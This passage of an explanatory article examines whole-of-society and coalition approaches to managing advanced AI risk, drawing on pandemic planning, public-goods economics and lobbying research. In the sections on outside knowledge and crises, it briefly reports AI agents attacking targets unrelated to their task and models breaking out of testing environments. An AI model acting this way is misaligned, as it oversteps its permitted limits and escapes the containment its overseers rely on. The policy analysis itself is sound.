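# Whole-of-society approaches to managing AI risk: what coalitions across parties, regions and sectors contribute

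## What a whole-of-society approach to risk is

A whole-of-society approach to risk gives government, business, civil society, philanthropy and the public each a part in managing it. Civil society here means organisations outside the state and business, such as charities, trade unions, churches and campaign groups. Health officials and civil defence planners developed the idea for pandemics, natural disasters and war. In such emergencies, a ministry controls only some of what keeps people alive, while power companies, food suppliers, volunteers and households control the rest. Some people who work on the risks of advanced AI now call for the same approach, and others dispute that it fits.

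### Related terms

A whole-of-government approach involves only the state. Ministries and agencies work together on a problem that none of them can solve alone. Christensen and Legreid (2007) quote the Australian government's 2004 definition, in which agencies work "across portfolio boundaries to achieve a shared goal". The aim is to overcome departmentalism, the habit of each ministry looking after its own field even when its policies undermine another's.

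The Canadian province of British Columbia tried a whole-of-society approach to chronic disease. Its health ministry knew that it could not meet its targets alone, because it had no power over matters such as access to affordable, healthy food. The Premier appointed a minister of state to coordinate all the provincial ministries. The transport ministry paid for cycle lanes, and the agriculture ministry supported a programme of community gardens and kitchens in 12 First Nations communities. The case comes from *Governance for health in the 21st century* (2011), a study by Ilona Kickbusch and David Gleicher for the World Health Organization's Regional Office for Europe.

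The same study treats the whole-of-society approach as an extension of this one that adds companies, civil society, parliamentarians and citizens to the ministries. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) compiled its *Glossary of Terms* (2020) for health officials. Its entry for the approach lists participants, taken from a 2011 UN declaration on noncommunicable diseases, but gives no definition. The list includes families, religious institutions, universities, the media and voluntary associations without reservation, but the private sector only "where and as appropriate". A likely reason for this caution is concern about conflicts of interest, since the glossary elsewhere quotes a 2014 UN text on protecting health policy from the undue influence they can allow.

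In multi-stakeholder governance, bodies outside the state share in decisions, as charities, foundations and companies do on the board of the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. A charity with a board seat has a vote whether or not it delivers any medicine. By contrast, a household that isolates a sick relative during an epidemic takes part in the work but has no vote on the plan. The WHO Regional Office for Europe separates the two less sharply, counting multi-stakeholder governance as part of the whole-of-society approach. Shared work and shared decisions often occur together, but a government can hand out tasks without sharing any decisions, so it helps to ask which of the two a proposal offers.

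### Where the term comes from

The approach entered international pandemic planning in April 2009 with WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness and response* (2009). The guidance replaced a 2005 plan, and WHO listed the "whole of society" approach among the main changes. The guidance asked national governments to lead, and to put laws, policies and money in place before a pandemic began. The health sector was to supply data on how the virus spread and whom it harmed, while other sectors kept essential services running. WHO also asked civil society organisations to pass on accurate information, counter rumours and provide services, and families to cover coughs, wash hands and isolate voluntarily when ill.

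WHO (2009) followed this in July with *Whole-of-society pandemic readiness*, guidelines for everyone outside the health sector. They are based on the way services depend on one another. A water utility needs electricity for its pumps, chemicals to treat the water, lorries to bring the chemicals and healthy staff to run the plant. If illness keeps enough people at home at any point in this chain, the water supply may fail, leaving the hospital without water. WHO therefore asked each provider of an essential service to map what it depends on and plan for losing it. Employers were to decide which functions could stop for a while and train substitutes for critical posts. Unions were to make sure employers met their duties to staff. Community groups were to carry official advice to people who might distrust officials. Governments were to test the whole plan in exercises at least once a year, with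 companies and civil society taking part.

WHO acknowledged that these guidelines were "not evidence-based". They came from expert discussion before the H1N1 influenza pandemic of 2009, and only real pandemics and disasters could test whether the approach works. The phrase "whole-of-society" has since spread, though its spread is not evidence that the approach works. It now appears in treaty law, in an article of the WHO Pandemic Agreement on whole-of-government and whole-of-society approaches. Member states approved the agreement by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, and adopted it by consensus the next day, 20 May 2025, according to IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* (2025).

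In the UN General Assembly's *Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction 2015–2030* (2015), governments extended the idea beyond disease to natural and man-made hazards, including technological ones. Under the framework, each state has the primary responsibility for reducing disaster risk, but the work requires "all-of-society engagement and partnership". States should encourage researchers to study how risks arise and change. They should encourage businesses, financial institutions and philanthropic foundations to build disaster risk into their management and investments, and to share non-sensitive data. They should also encourage the media to give the public accurate information and support early warnings. Companies are not required to do any of this, although the General Assembly wanted any commitments they and others make to be specific and dated.

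Finland has gone further in assigning responsibilities. It has published national preparedness strategies since 2003, included non-governmental organisations from 2010, and moved from a state-centred model to a whole-of-society one in 2017. The current version, the Finnish Government's *Security Strategy for Society* (2025), divides the work into 56 tasks, from safeguarding the water supply to holding elections, and assigns nearly every one to a named ministry or group of ministries. Companies own and run most of the critical infrastructure, and in many sectors the law requires them to keep operating in all circumstances. Voluntary organisations coordinate volunteers in support of the authorities. Individuals must prepare for serious shortages of everyday goods, and also contribute through national defence duty, compulsory schooling and taxes. The strategy gathers in one place duties that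 already rest on statute, agreements or goodwill, and creates no new ones.

The Swedish Civil Defence and Resilience Agency's *Total defence* describes a duty on all citizens, from the year they turn 16 to the end of the year they turn 70, under Sweden's total defence system. Private businesses, non-profit organisations, faith communities and the culture sector all belong to civil defence, the non-military part of the system. The agency has prepared a guide to crisis and war for 130,000 workplaces, which have about 85 per cent of the country's employees, as it announced in *New brochure to strengthen the role of businesses in total defence*.

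The phrase "whole-of-society" covers anything from advice on hand washing to a duty in wartime, so someone who proposes such an approach to a new risk has said very little until they specify which tasks are compulsory. WHO, the UN General Assembly and the two Nordic governments all agree that the state leads. WHO called national government the natural leader, and in Finland the authority with legal responsibility for a task stays in charge while others support it. A coalition of charities, churches and companies that works without any government is not what these bodies meant by the phrase, even if it uses the same name.

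### Campaigning for a rule and doing the work

Groups from different parts of society form advocacy coalitions to campaign for rules or policy changes. They also form operating partnerships, in which each member does part of the work of preventing harm or responding to it.

In a small example of advocacy, a group of intensive-care specialists in New Zealand set out in 1987 to reduce road deaths. They persuaded newspapers and the coroner to use the word "crash" instead of "accident", which suggests that nobody could have prevented the event. They took every new death to the media at once and presented the victims as individuals. Median barriers, which stop cars from crossing into oncoming traffic, became a public issue, and in July 1988 Parliament received a petition from Auckland with 16,000 signatures. The Prime Minister then announced that all motorways, new and old, would have the barriers.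 Auckland had its barriers by 1992. The WHO Regional Office for Europe credits the decision to growing pressure on the transport ministry, which is plausible, but it doesn't estimate what the ministry would have built anyway. Almost every claim that a campaign succeeded has this problem of a missing counterfactual.

Finland's National Emergency Supply Organisation is a partnership of companies, authorities and other organisations that are critical to the country's supplies. Their job is to keep goods and services moving in a crisis. They meet by sector and in smaller groups called pools, which between them cover the main supply chains. A national council supervises the work and confirms its general objectives, and regional committees prepare their own areas, according to the Finnish Government.

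The WHO Regional Office for Europe describes the barriers under the heading of the whole-of-society approach, right after a checklist for government planning, and does not distinguish between the two. The difference between a campaign and a partnership affects who has to join. A campaign can succeed against the wishes of the firms it wants to regulate, but a partnership to keep fuel flowing fails if the owner of the depots stays out, however many others join. Success also differs, because a campaign aims for a rule that would not otherwise exist, while a partnership aims to get work done when it is needed. Many organisations do both, so the distinction applies to what a group is doing at a given time. The UN General Assembly, for example, wanted civil society groups to help carry out disaster plans and also to advocate for better ones.

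### Three kinds of advanced AI risk

Advanced AI risk means large-scale harm from the most capable AI systems. People may deliberately misuse a system, for instance to attack computer networks or develop a biological weapon. A system may act against the wishes of the people responsible for it, who cannot correct or stop it. Or a company or government that controls the most capable systems may gain so much power over everyone else that elections, courts and competitors can no longer check it. The evidence is strongest for misuse. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes criminals and groups associated with states using AI tools in real cyberattacks. It also reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Loss of control is harder to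 assess. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) lists it among the catastrophic risks whose triggering conditions researchers still understand poorly.

Bengio and colleagues divide AI risks differently, into malicious use, malfunctions (which include loss of control) and systemic risks such as effects on jobs. Qiao and colleagues, writing for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, use five areas. Neither group treats concentration of power as a separate category. This section does because it bears directly on who should have a part in managing AI. A scheme that leaves every decision with one company or government might reduce misuse while concentrating power further.

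### The actors in December 2026

Qiao and colleagues argue that responsibilities should follow what each actor actually controls, knows and can respond to. By that measure, the few frontier companies that train the most capable AI models come first. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead in the United States, and Alibaba and DeepSeek are among their Chinese rivals. These companies decide what to train, how to test it and when to release it. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated documents in 2025 on how they plan to manage risks from more capable models. Most such measures are voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to write some into law.

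Nearly all frontier AI companies have their headquarters in the United States or China. Those two governments can therefore most directly impose a binding rule, meaning a legal duty that an authority can enforce, on how the most capable models are made.

States other than the United States and China can regulate what companies sell on their territory, fund research and bring governments together. The middle powers, those with real diplomatic or economic weight, have done much of this convening. Britain hosted the first AI safety summit in 2023, and its AI Security Institute provides the secretariat for the report by Bengio and colleagues, whose advisory panel has nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The countries listed include China but not the United States. Many states have formal institutions but few working procedures. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24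 countries using public information up to August 2026 and found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation. Fewer than 30 per cent, however, had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses, the kind of routine task an operating partnership depends on.

Outside companies and governments, philanthropic funders such as Coefficient Giving (until 2025 Open Philanthropy) pay for safety research and campaigning. Trade unions, including the American federation AFL-CIO, bargain and lobby over how employers use AI. Churches, most prominently the Catholic Church, address the moral questions. Campaign groups range from the Future of Life Institute, which organises open letters and lobbies governments, to PauseAI, whose volunteers demonstrate for a halt to developing more powerful systems. Some of these groups are better represented than others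 in expert assessments of the risks. Bengio and colleagues name 30 civil society reviewers, mostly research institutes, think tanks and academies, and 18 from industry, but no unions or churches.

Users are the largest group. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, and by December more than a billion people used AI. In some countries over half the population uses it, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably still below a tenth. The pandemic planners of 2009 could give households a task that slowed the virus itself. AI users can choose which products they use and how, and many of them can press for rules as voters, but they have no direct control over how a company trains its next model.

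## Who must take part in managing AI risk, and why that is disputed

Many people think the companies building AI cannot manage its risks alone, even if they disagree about how dangerous it is. Cornelia Walther, a visiting scholar at the Wharton business school, argues this in *Tech Companies Can’t Stop an AI Apocalypse Alone* (2026). Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" in an open letter, according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). Some company leaders agree, including Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said at a Vatican event that AI development needs outside guidance, according to SDG News' *From Inside the Machine*, which cites a Reuters report.

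The case for a whole-of-society approach has to establish more than this. A government could simply take over what the companies cannot do and leave unions, charities, churches and users with no part. The argument for bringing them in has five premises, which different authors supply:

1. No single actor controls everything that determines how dangerous advanced AI becomes.
2. Competition pushes companies to take less care than the public would want.
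3. A rule protects people only for as long as successive governments keep it.
4. People who bear a risk have a claim to a say in it.
5. Much of the knowledge about harm lies outside the companies.

### Who controls the levers

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, drawn up by AI researchers from many countries, holds that coalitions can often address AI risks better than individual companies or countries, because the risks are global. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives an example in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Frontier models need advanced chips, and he wants the United States to coordinate its export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment with like-minded states. Countries without frontier companies have also contributed. Eileen Donahoe cited the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus as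 examples at a session summarised in Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*.

Türk, by contrast, told the UN Human Rights Council that a handful of men hold almost unlimited power over AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). If he is right, very few people make the decisions that matter most, and one government has authority over many of them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* lists existing powers that the US government might use on frontier models. They include the Defense Production Act, export regulations, emergency economic powers, conditions on federal funding and the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection powers, but none of them would bind a company in China.

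The premise that managing AI risk requires many actors holds better for some risks than for others. Defence against misuse involves many actors, because banks, hospitals and software firms run the systems that attackers target. Loss of control depends much more on what a few companies do while training and testing a model. With concentration of power, the premise comes close to assuming that control is spread out, when the worry is that it is not.

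### Competition between companies

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) uses the economics of public goods to explain the pressure on companies. A lower chance of an AI catastrophe is a public good because it is available to everyone, and one person's benefit from it leaves no less for others. A company that delays a release for more testing pays the whole cost, while its rivals and everyone else share the benefit. Each company therefore has an incentive to let others pay for safety, which economists call free-riding, and total spending on safety ends up too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that even when every company wants a safety measure, none can be sure the others will keep to it.

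*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of papers from AI safety and AI ethics, found that researchers who discuss AI races largely agree that competition undermines precautions. They disagree mainly about whether anyone can make cooperation credible and enforceable. Only about one in seven papers in each group discussed races, so the finding reflects only the views of researchers who chose to write about them.

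Anthropic hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still had that hope in September but concluded that the industry must also slow down. He wrote that a company acting alone can let outside evaluators work inside it, and Anthropic committed to doing so. Common limits on the pace of progress need the other companies to take part. They also need government support, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. Governments would have to handle coordination with authoritarian states.

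The political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts what Amodei writes about a race to the bottom. But he points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public, and he questions whether the industry should police itself. A company in the lead might well gain from a rule that slows everyone. That is a reason for someone else to write the rule, but it doesn't make the race less real. A national legislature could write and enforce such a rule without help from a church or a charity, though, so the premise about competition supports only the claim that government must take part.

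### Rules that outlast a government

In 2023, a US executive order required companies building powerful AI models to share safety details with the government. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that this oversight disappeared when the administration changed. It argues that AI safety needs commitment over years or decades, while political systems work on much shorter timescales. In his June essay, Amodei looks to a "broad nonpartisan coalition", arguing that testing models before release and controlling chip exports appeal to people across the political spectrum.

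The lost reporting duty is at least as good an argument for putting rules into law as for widening the coalition behind them, because a new president can revoke an earlier president's order, whereas repealing a statute takes an act of Congress. The two are connected, since a bill usually needs votes from both parties to pass the US Senate. In September 2026, Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) reported that the United States still had no mandatory national framework for AI companies. Some states had gone further, including California, New York and Illinois, where Anthropic supported laws that make developers disclose more about safety.

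Durability is also a drawback when a rule is bad. Drawing on Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary policy, Amodei writes that when a company fixes a list of safety requirements in advance, the ones that turn out to matter little can take up 95 per cent of the compliance effort, while some of the largest risks are missing from the list. Amending a law takes much longer than rewriting a company policy. Anthropic's legislative proposal is meant to avoid this problem by fixing the authority in law and leaving the methods open. Qualified third parties would test models for four risks (cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research that speeds up the other three), and the government could block a release. A coalition that wants a rule to last probably has to agree on a similar design, which is harder to campaign for than a simple prohibition.

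### A say for those at risk

Mary Robinson, a former President of Ireland and member of The Elders, a group of former leaders, writes on the group's website that safe and accountable AI is a matter of "political and moral imperatives affecting everyone." Scott Galloway (2026) argues in *Oppenheimer, Inc* that a small number of players take the gains from AI and pass the risks to the public. Amodei writes that society must have a say in how people use the technology.

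The moral premise that people exposed to a risk should have a say in managing it is strongest for people outside the country where an AI model is built. People in Kenya or Brazil would suffer from a catastrophe that began with a model trained in California, but they do not elect anyone who regulates that model. This supports giving other states a part in managing AI risk. Americans already have elections and courts, so for them the case for giving unions or churches separate seats depends on showing that elections represent their interests in AI badly. That is plausible for a technical subject, but it needs its own evidence.

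Not everyone at risk from AI would ask for more caution. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Blomquist and colleagues warn that safety requirements should not unduly hold back the use of AI to reduce poverty. A fair hearing for everyone affected would include patients who want faster drug development.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) gives a reason to think that sharing decisions also makes them safer. Suppose two groups could govern a powerful AI system, and each would expose the public to certain risks in pursuit of its own goals. A disaster would hurt both groups. If they govern together, both have reason to protect public safety, and each will oppose gambles that only the other favours. The paper adds that involving more groups is "not automatically helpful". Two groups that favour the same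 gamble will not restrain each other, and two that favour different gambles may agree to support each other's. The safety benefit therefore depends much more on how the groups differ than on how many there are.

### Knowledge outside the companies

For nearly a year and a half, Anthropic has tracked how people use its model Claude, but Amodei acknowledges that governments hold kinds of employment data that the company cannot get. Employers and unions see which jobs disappear. Similarly, the owner of a system damaged in an attack likely sees things that the model's developer may not. Amodei's September essay describes an incident involving OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to its task.

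Other knowledge is held almost entirely inside AI companies. Outsiders cannot observe what a model does during training unless the company allows it, and Amodei repeats an old objection to regulation, associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs. Companies and outsiders therefore need to share what they know with each other, which is a case for evaluators inside the companies as well as reports from victims outside them. Someone must also be able to act on that information. An op-ed in The Progressive (2026) complained that California makes companies report AI catastrophes within fifteen days but gives no government body the power to do anything about them.

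### How efforts add up

The premises show that several kinds of actor have something to contribute, but not how many must contribute before a measure works. The economist Jack Hirshleifer supplies the basic theory for the second question in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983). Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of individual contributions. Hirshleifer described two other possibilities. Under a weakest-link rule, the community gets only the smallest contribution, and under a best-shot rule it gets the largest. If three members contribute 2, 5 and 9 units, the community has 16 units under the sum rule, 2 under the weakest-link rule and 9 under the best-shot rule.

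The incentive to free-ride differs between these cases. When efforts add up, a member who does less saves all of that effort but loses only a share of the benefit, so everyone is tempted to do a little less. In a weakest-link case, nobody else can make up for the missing effort. If the members are alike and each expects the others to do their part, raising the common level by one unit takes one unit of effort from each member and brings each the full benefit, so self-interest and the common interest agree. In a best-shot case, one member's effort benefits everyone, so each has a reason to wait for another to act. Hirshleifer showed that underprovision is considerably milder under the weakest-link rule, and worse under the best-shot rule, than when efforts add up. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested all three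 versions with human players, and the results strongly confirmed the theory. Real cases often fall between Hirshleifer's two rules, which Cornes (2007) treats as the extremes of a range that includes "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods.

Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) applies the idea to relations between states, using examples that Jonathan Anomaly (2009) describes in a review. One capable country could protect the whole world from an asteroid by building a system to deflect it. Eradicating polio requires every country to take part, because the virus can spread again from the last place that has it. Slowing climate change falls between the two, since it requires most large emitters but can succeed without small ones such as Monaco. Barrett gives a separate chapter to mutual restraint, meaning agreements on what states ought not to do.

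The table applies these rules to three measures for advanced AI.

| Measure | How efforts add up | Who has to take part | If one actor stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Mostly best effort: one good method can serve everyone | A few well-funded teams to find the method, then every frontier company to use it | Little effect on discovery, but serious if a frontier company ignores the result |
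| Incident reporting | Mostly a sum: each report adds to the picture | Frontier companies, firms that use their models, victims, and an authority that collects the reports | A gap about as large as that actor's share of AI use |
| A halt to training | Weakest link: one actor that continues can defeat the purpose | Every company able to train the most capable models, and the states that can stop them | The halt may fail entirely |

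Safety research needs the fewest participants. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed a joint international safety project because safety research, as a public good, may be underfunded by default. It expected a few willing actors to lead the project, such as the US and UK governments, leading AI companies and civil society groups. However, Blomquist and colleagues note that some safety work also makes models more capable, so a company or state may keep a discovery to itself.

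Broad participation is most useful in incident reporting, which takes little effort from each participant. A hospital's report of a failure is useful even if the hospital next door reports nothing. The total benefit is only approximately a simple sum of participants' contributions, because a frontier company that did not report would leave a much larger gap than a hospital that did not.

A halt is far more demanding. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that five actors can train the most capable models, that all five must comply, and that each is 90 per cent likely to do so. If they decide independently, the chance that all five comply is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 per cent. To raise that chance to 90 per cent, each would have to be about 98 per cent likely to comply. If the 90 per cent covers only a single year, and each year is independent of the others, the chance that all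 five comply for three years is about 21 per cent. Research, by contrast, can succeed even if only one team does. If five independent teams each have a 30 per cent chance of finding a method, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83 per cent.

The assumption that actors decide independently is doubtful. If inspectors can show each actor that the others have stopped, the actors' decisions will tend to move together, and the chance that all comply could rise towards 90 per cent. With the same individual odds, it could also fall as low as 50 per cent if some actors see the others' restraint as a chance to overtake them. Because of that temptation, Hirshleifer's encouraging result about weakest links doesn't apply to a halt. In his model nobody gains by contributing less than the rest, but a company that keeps training while its rivals stop may gain a great deal. A halt therefore belongs with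 the cases in Barrett's chapter on mutual restraint.

A halt works only if every company that can train the AI models it covers complies, whether or not that company signs the agreement. If there are five such companies, a hundred unions and churches could join the call for a halt without changing the number that must comply. Their support would instead raise the odds that any one of the five does. Leaving a capable sixth company out of the talks would make the talks easier, but that company could still train the models.

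Economics can only partly settle this dispute. Anomaly criticises Barrett for stretching the idea of a public good to cover disputed aims, and argues that the idea works best for outcomes that everyone considers beneficial, whatever their moral views. Keeping control of AI systems probably qualifies, but a halt to training does not, since many people think its harms would outweigh its benefits.

### Whether a small group would do better

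If a few states and companies control the most important means of managing AI risk, they might do the job faster than any broad coalition. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors with enough resources and incentive to provide a public good whether or not others help. A great power could set and enforce safety standards in its own interest and also protect everyone else. Barrett likewise writes that states, alone or in small groups, can supply public goods that depend on a single best effort. In Amodei's June proposal, a version of this approach, democracies would start a coalition, share chips among themselves, deny them to adversaries, and admit other countries as they met the coalition's standards. Much of the proposal's appeal is speed, because by his account AI could go from a toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the years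 that Congress may take to act.

Blomquist and colleagues reply that a great power acting alone may provoke the others to race, and so lose some of the safety it provides. The Singapore Consensus also rejects the view that AI progress is a contest between powers. This objection applies to Amodei's coalition, which would deny chips to China, although Chinese companies would have to take part in any halt. A small group is also a poor safeguard when the danger is concentrated power, because it can hardly check its own power. Amodei doubts that anyone can safely entrust very capable AI wholly to either governments or companies, and he wants checks on both. A small group therefore looks adequate for research and common testing standards, and may be the only realistic way to begin, but it cannot deliver a worldwide halt unless it includes China.

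A related complaint is that broad participation slows decisions and weakens them. Each added member has interests to protect, and if every member can block a decision, the group will agree only to what its most reluctant member accepts. Broad participation may also blur responsibility, because saying that AI safety is everybody's job gives the leading developers an excuse. Blomquist and colleagues insist that a shared duty must not reduce the accountability of the leading developers and states, which have by far the most leverage.

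Defenders of breadth can answer that participants need not hold a veto. Finland, for instance, involves companies and volunteers but leaves ministries in charge. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021) summarises a review by Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum, which found that government regulation, private markets and self-organised communities can each solve some collective problems, but none solves them all. This finding supports a mixture of approaches, with different members for different problems. It does not support one large body that decides everything by consensus, and the complaint about dilution seems right for such a body. Research into lobbying offers some evidence on the separate question of whether breadth helps a campaign win.

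### Whether AI needs special measures at all

Other critics question the danger the coalition is meant to address. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect its effects to be large but to arrive over decades, at the pace that people and organisations learn to use it. They doubt that policy should start from the prospect of a superintelligence beyond human control, and think measures designed for one would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology. For example, restricting powerful models to a few trusted developers would concentrate power and leave society dependent on those developers making no mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to build resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it.

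The main reply, in Amodei's essays, concerns the speed of AI progress. He notes that four years earlier AI models could hardly produce one sensible line of code, and that they now write most of the code at the leading AI companies. He also worries that within 6 to 12 months of September 2026, a more capable swarm than the one in the Hugging Face incident could take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Resilience works when people can repair the damage and learn from it before the next failure, and some failures might not allow that. His forecast is one executive's judgement about a type of event that has not yet happened. But the speed of progress in coding and research is no longer in doubt, and it makes a plan that counts on decades of adjustment look risky. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that a capable model can exist in a laboratory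 long before it changes the economy. That is a fair point about jobs, but a weaker one about cyberattacks, which can happen before the technology is widely adopted.

The two sides agree more on who should take part than on what to fear. A resilience policy requires more of society to take part than a halt does, because hospitals, banks and software firms have to defend themselves. Both sides also want better monitoring of failures. Even Amodei compares today's models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are normal technologies with strict regulators, and reserves the comparison with nuclear materials for a later stage. A coalition working on incident reporting could therefore include people from both sides, but it would probably split if it demanded a halt.

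### Whether cooperation has to wait for a crisis

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a March 2026 paper from the London think tank Chatham House, warns that rapid progress towards global governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing are too serious to ignore. On this view, a coalition built in calm times will do little beyond holding meetings. Hirshleifer's theory lends the idea some support. He argued that people behave so unselfishly in disasters because these come close to weakest-link conditions, in which everyone's survival may depend on each person doing their duty.

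The record of governments is less encouraging. Blomquist and colleagues cite COVID-19, an obvious crisis in which the world still under-provided critical medical supplies and failed to distribute vaccines fairly. September 2026 offers a smaller test. An Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning, and OpenAI and Anthropic had announced that models had broken out of testing environments. According to Karpf, the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably to Amodei's call to slow down. Axios listed several bills before Congress, including a permanent ban on superintelligence. The alarm quickly produced statements and proposals, but it had not yet produced a binding national rule. A defender of the crisis view could say that Chatham House means something more serious than a scare in which nobody was hurt.

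Andrea Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, rejects waiting and wants governments to act before "another warning shot". His argument is strongest for loss of control, where the first real crisis might also be the last chance to respond. The op-ed in The Progressive is closer to the Chatham House view. It proposes legislation that is ready to pass when a crisis makes that possible, and legal authority, set up in advance, to shut down a dangerous system immediately. A few lawyers and legislators can draft a bill ahead of time, but Congress would have to vote for the shutdown power before the crisis, which the pessimists expect it not to do.

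## How broad to make a coalition: evidence from lobbying research

Campaigners for a binding rule on AI have to decide how many groups to bring in, and what kinds. Political scientists have compared lobbying coalitions on many issues to find out which ones get the policies they want. Their work covers advocacy coalitions, not operating partnerships.

A coalition can be broad because it has many members, because its members have different interests, or because they come from both sides of party politics. A coalition of a software company, a nurses' union and a church has only three members, but it represents more kinds of interest than a coalition of a hundred software companies.

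### Mixed results on coalitions in general

*Information collusion in lobbying coalitions* (Dodyk, 2024) reports that the first studies found either no link or a negative one between working in a coalition and getting the desired policy. Later researchers looked more closely at the members. Nelson and Yackee (2012) found that coalitions influenced US federal regulations when they showed a consensus and included members who could supply technical information. Mahoney and Baumgartner (2015) found that coalitions were likely to succeed in Congress when they involved government officials.

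Pritoni, Bitonti and Montalbano's *Lobbying coalitions and their determinants* reviews 80 articles published between 1985 and 2023 and describes the results on coalitions' success as contradictory. One difficulty is that researchers define coalitions differently. Most of the articles require some coordination between members, but 12 count everyone on the same side of an issue, whether or not they coordinate.

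Who forms coalitions also matters. Pritoni and colleagues found that weak groups generally rely on coalitions more than strong ones do, and that groups are more likely to join one when an issue is contentious. A coalition of weak groups working on a contentious issue could lose more often than a rich company lobbying alone, yet still do better than its members would have done separately. That may explain some of the poor early results.

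### Many interests or many members

Most bills in the US Congress die in committee. Committees took up only about 7 per cent of the bills introduced between 2005 and 2014, according to Lorenz's *Prioritized Interests* (2017). To find out how lobbying affects which bills they take up, Lorenz used the records of MapLight, a non-profit that collects the public positions of companies and campaign groups from letters, websites and news reports. His sample has 4,757 bills on which at least one group had taken a position.

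Lorenz sorted the groups into 430 industries and causes and counted how many of these were represented on each side of a bill. Three drug companies count as one interest, while a doctors' association, a health insurer and a consumer group count as three. He subtracted the opponents' total from the supporters' and tested whether the difference predicted that the committee would hold a session to amend the bill or send it to the full chamber. He controlled for the sponsor's position, the number of cosponsors, the policy area and the total number of groups lobbying.

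Lorenz compared bills one standard deviation above and below the average in net diversity, a gap of about 18 interests. The bills with higher net diversity had a 9.3 per cent better chance of committee action (percentage points, judging from his coefficients). In the same comparison for the number of organisations, a gap of about 43, the bills with the higher number had a 10.8-point lower chance. Donations from the political action committees of the industries involved made almost no difference, and Lorenz could not statistically distinguish their effect from zero.

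The negative result for size needs careful reading because the model includes both the total number of groups lobbying and how evenly matched the two sides are, and one more supporter changes both. I added up Lorenz's coefficients, leaving donations aside, to estimate the combined effect. When supporters already outnumber opponents, a new member from an industry already in the coalition lowers the odds of committee action by about 1 per cent, while one from a new industry raises them by about 2 per cent. When opponents are ahead, a new member raises the odds by about 2 per cent if its industry is already in the coalition and by about 6 per cent if it is not. Recruiting from the same industries therefore helps a side that is outnumbered, but not one that is already ahead.

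All of these effects are small compared with the effect of who sponsors the bill. By the same coefficients, replacing a minority-party sponsor from outside the committee with a majority-party sponsor who sits on it has about the same effect as adding 76 interests. Lorenz also found a clear association with diversity for majority-party bills and for bills introduced when different parties controlled Congress and the White House, but none for minority-party bills as a whole.

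In LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, Lorenz gives two examples from Donald Trump's first term. The Republican bill to replace the Affordable Care Act failed, and its opponents represented a much wider range of interests than its supporters. The Republican tax cuts passed, although more organisations opposed them than supported them, and their supporters represented a wider range of interests than their opponents. Two bills prove little by themselves, but the tax cuts show that a side can have fewer organisations and still be more diverse.

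### When attention is high

Junk (2019), in *When Diversity Works*, studied 122 active coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. She tested whether a coalition's success in getting the policy it wanted depended on the diversity of its members and the salience of the issue. Junk uses "salience" to mean attention from lobbyists, which is high when many advocates compete over the same issue, rather than the more usual public and press attention.

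Diverse coalitions succeeded significantly more often than uniform ones on highly salient issues, but less often on issues of low salience. Junk suggests that when many groups are lobbying, policymakers have more to fear from a decision that lacks broad support. The competition also gives members of a diverse coalition a stronger reason to settle their differences and work together efficiently. On less salient issues, the effort of cooperating brings them little reward. Junk finds the result perhaps worrying, because policymakers may respond to broad support only on issues that many groups are lobbying on.

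Junk's sample is small, with fewer than three coalitions per issue on average, and all five countries have parliamentary governments that work differently from Congress. Lorenz's result is at least consistent with hers. His sample comes from MapLight, which researches bills that make the news or move forward, so it leans towards salient issues, where Junk found that diversity helps.

### Different organisations and different parties

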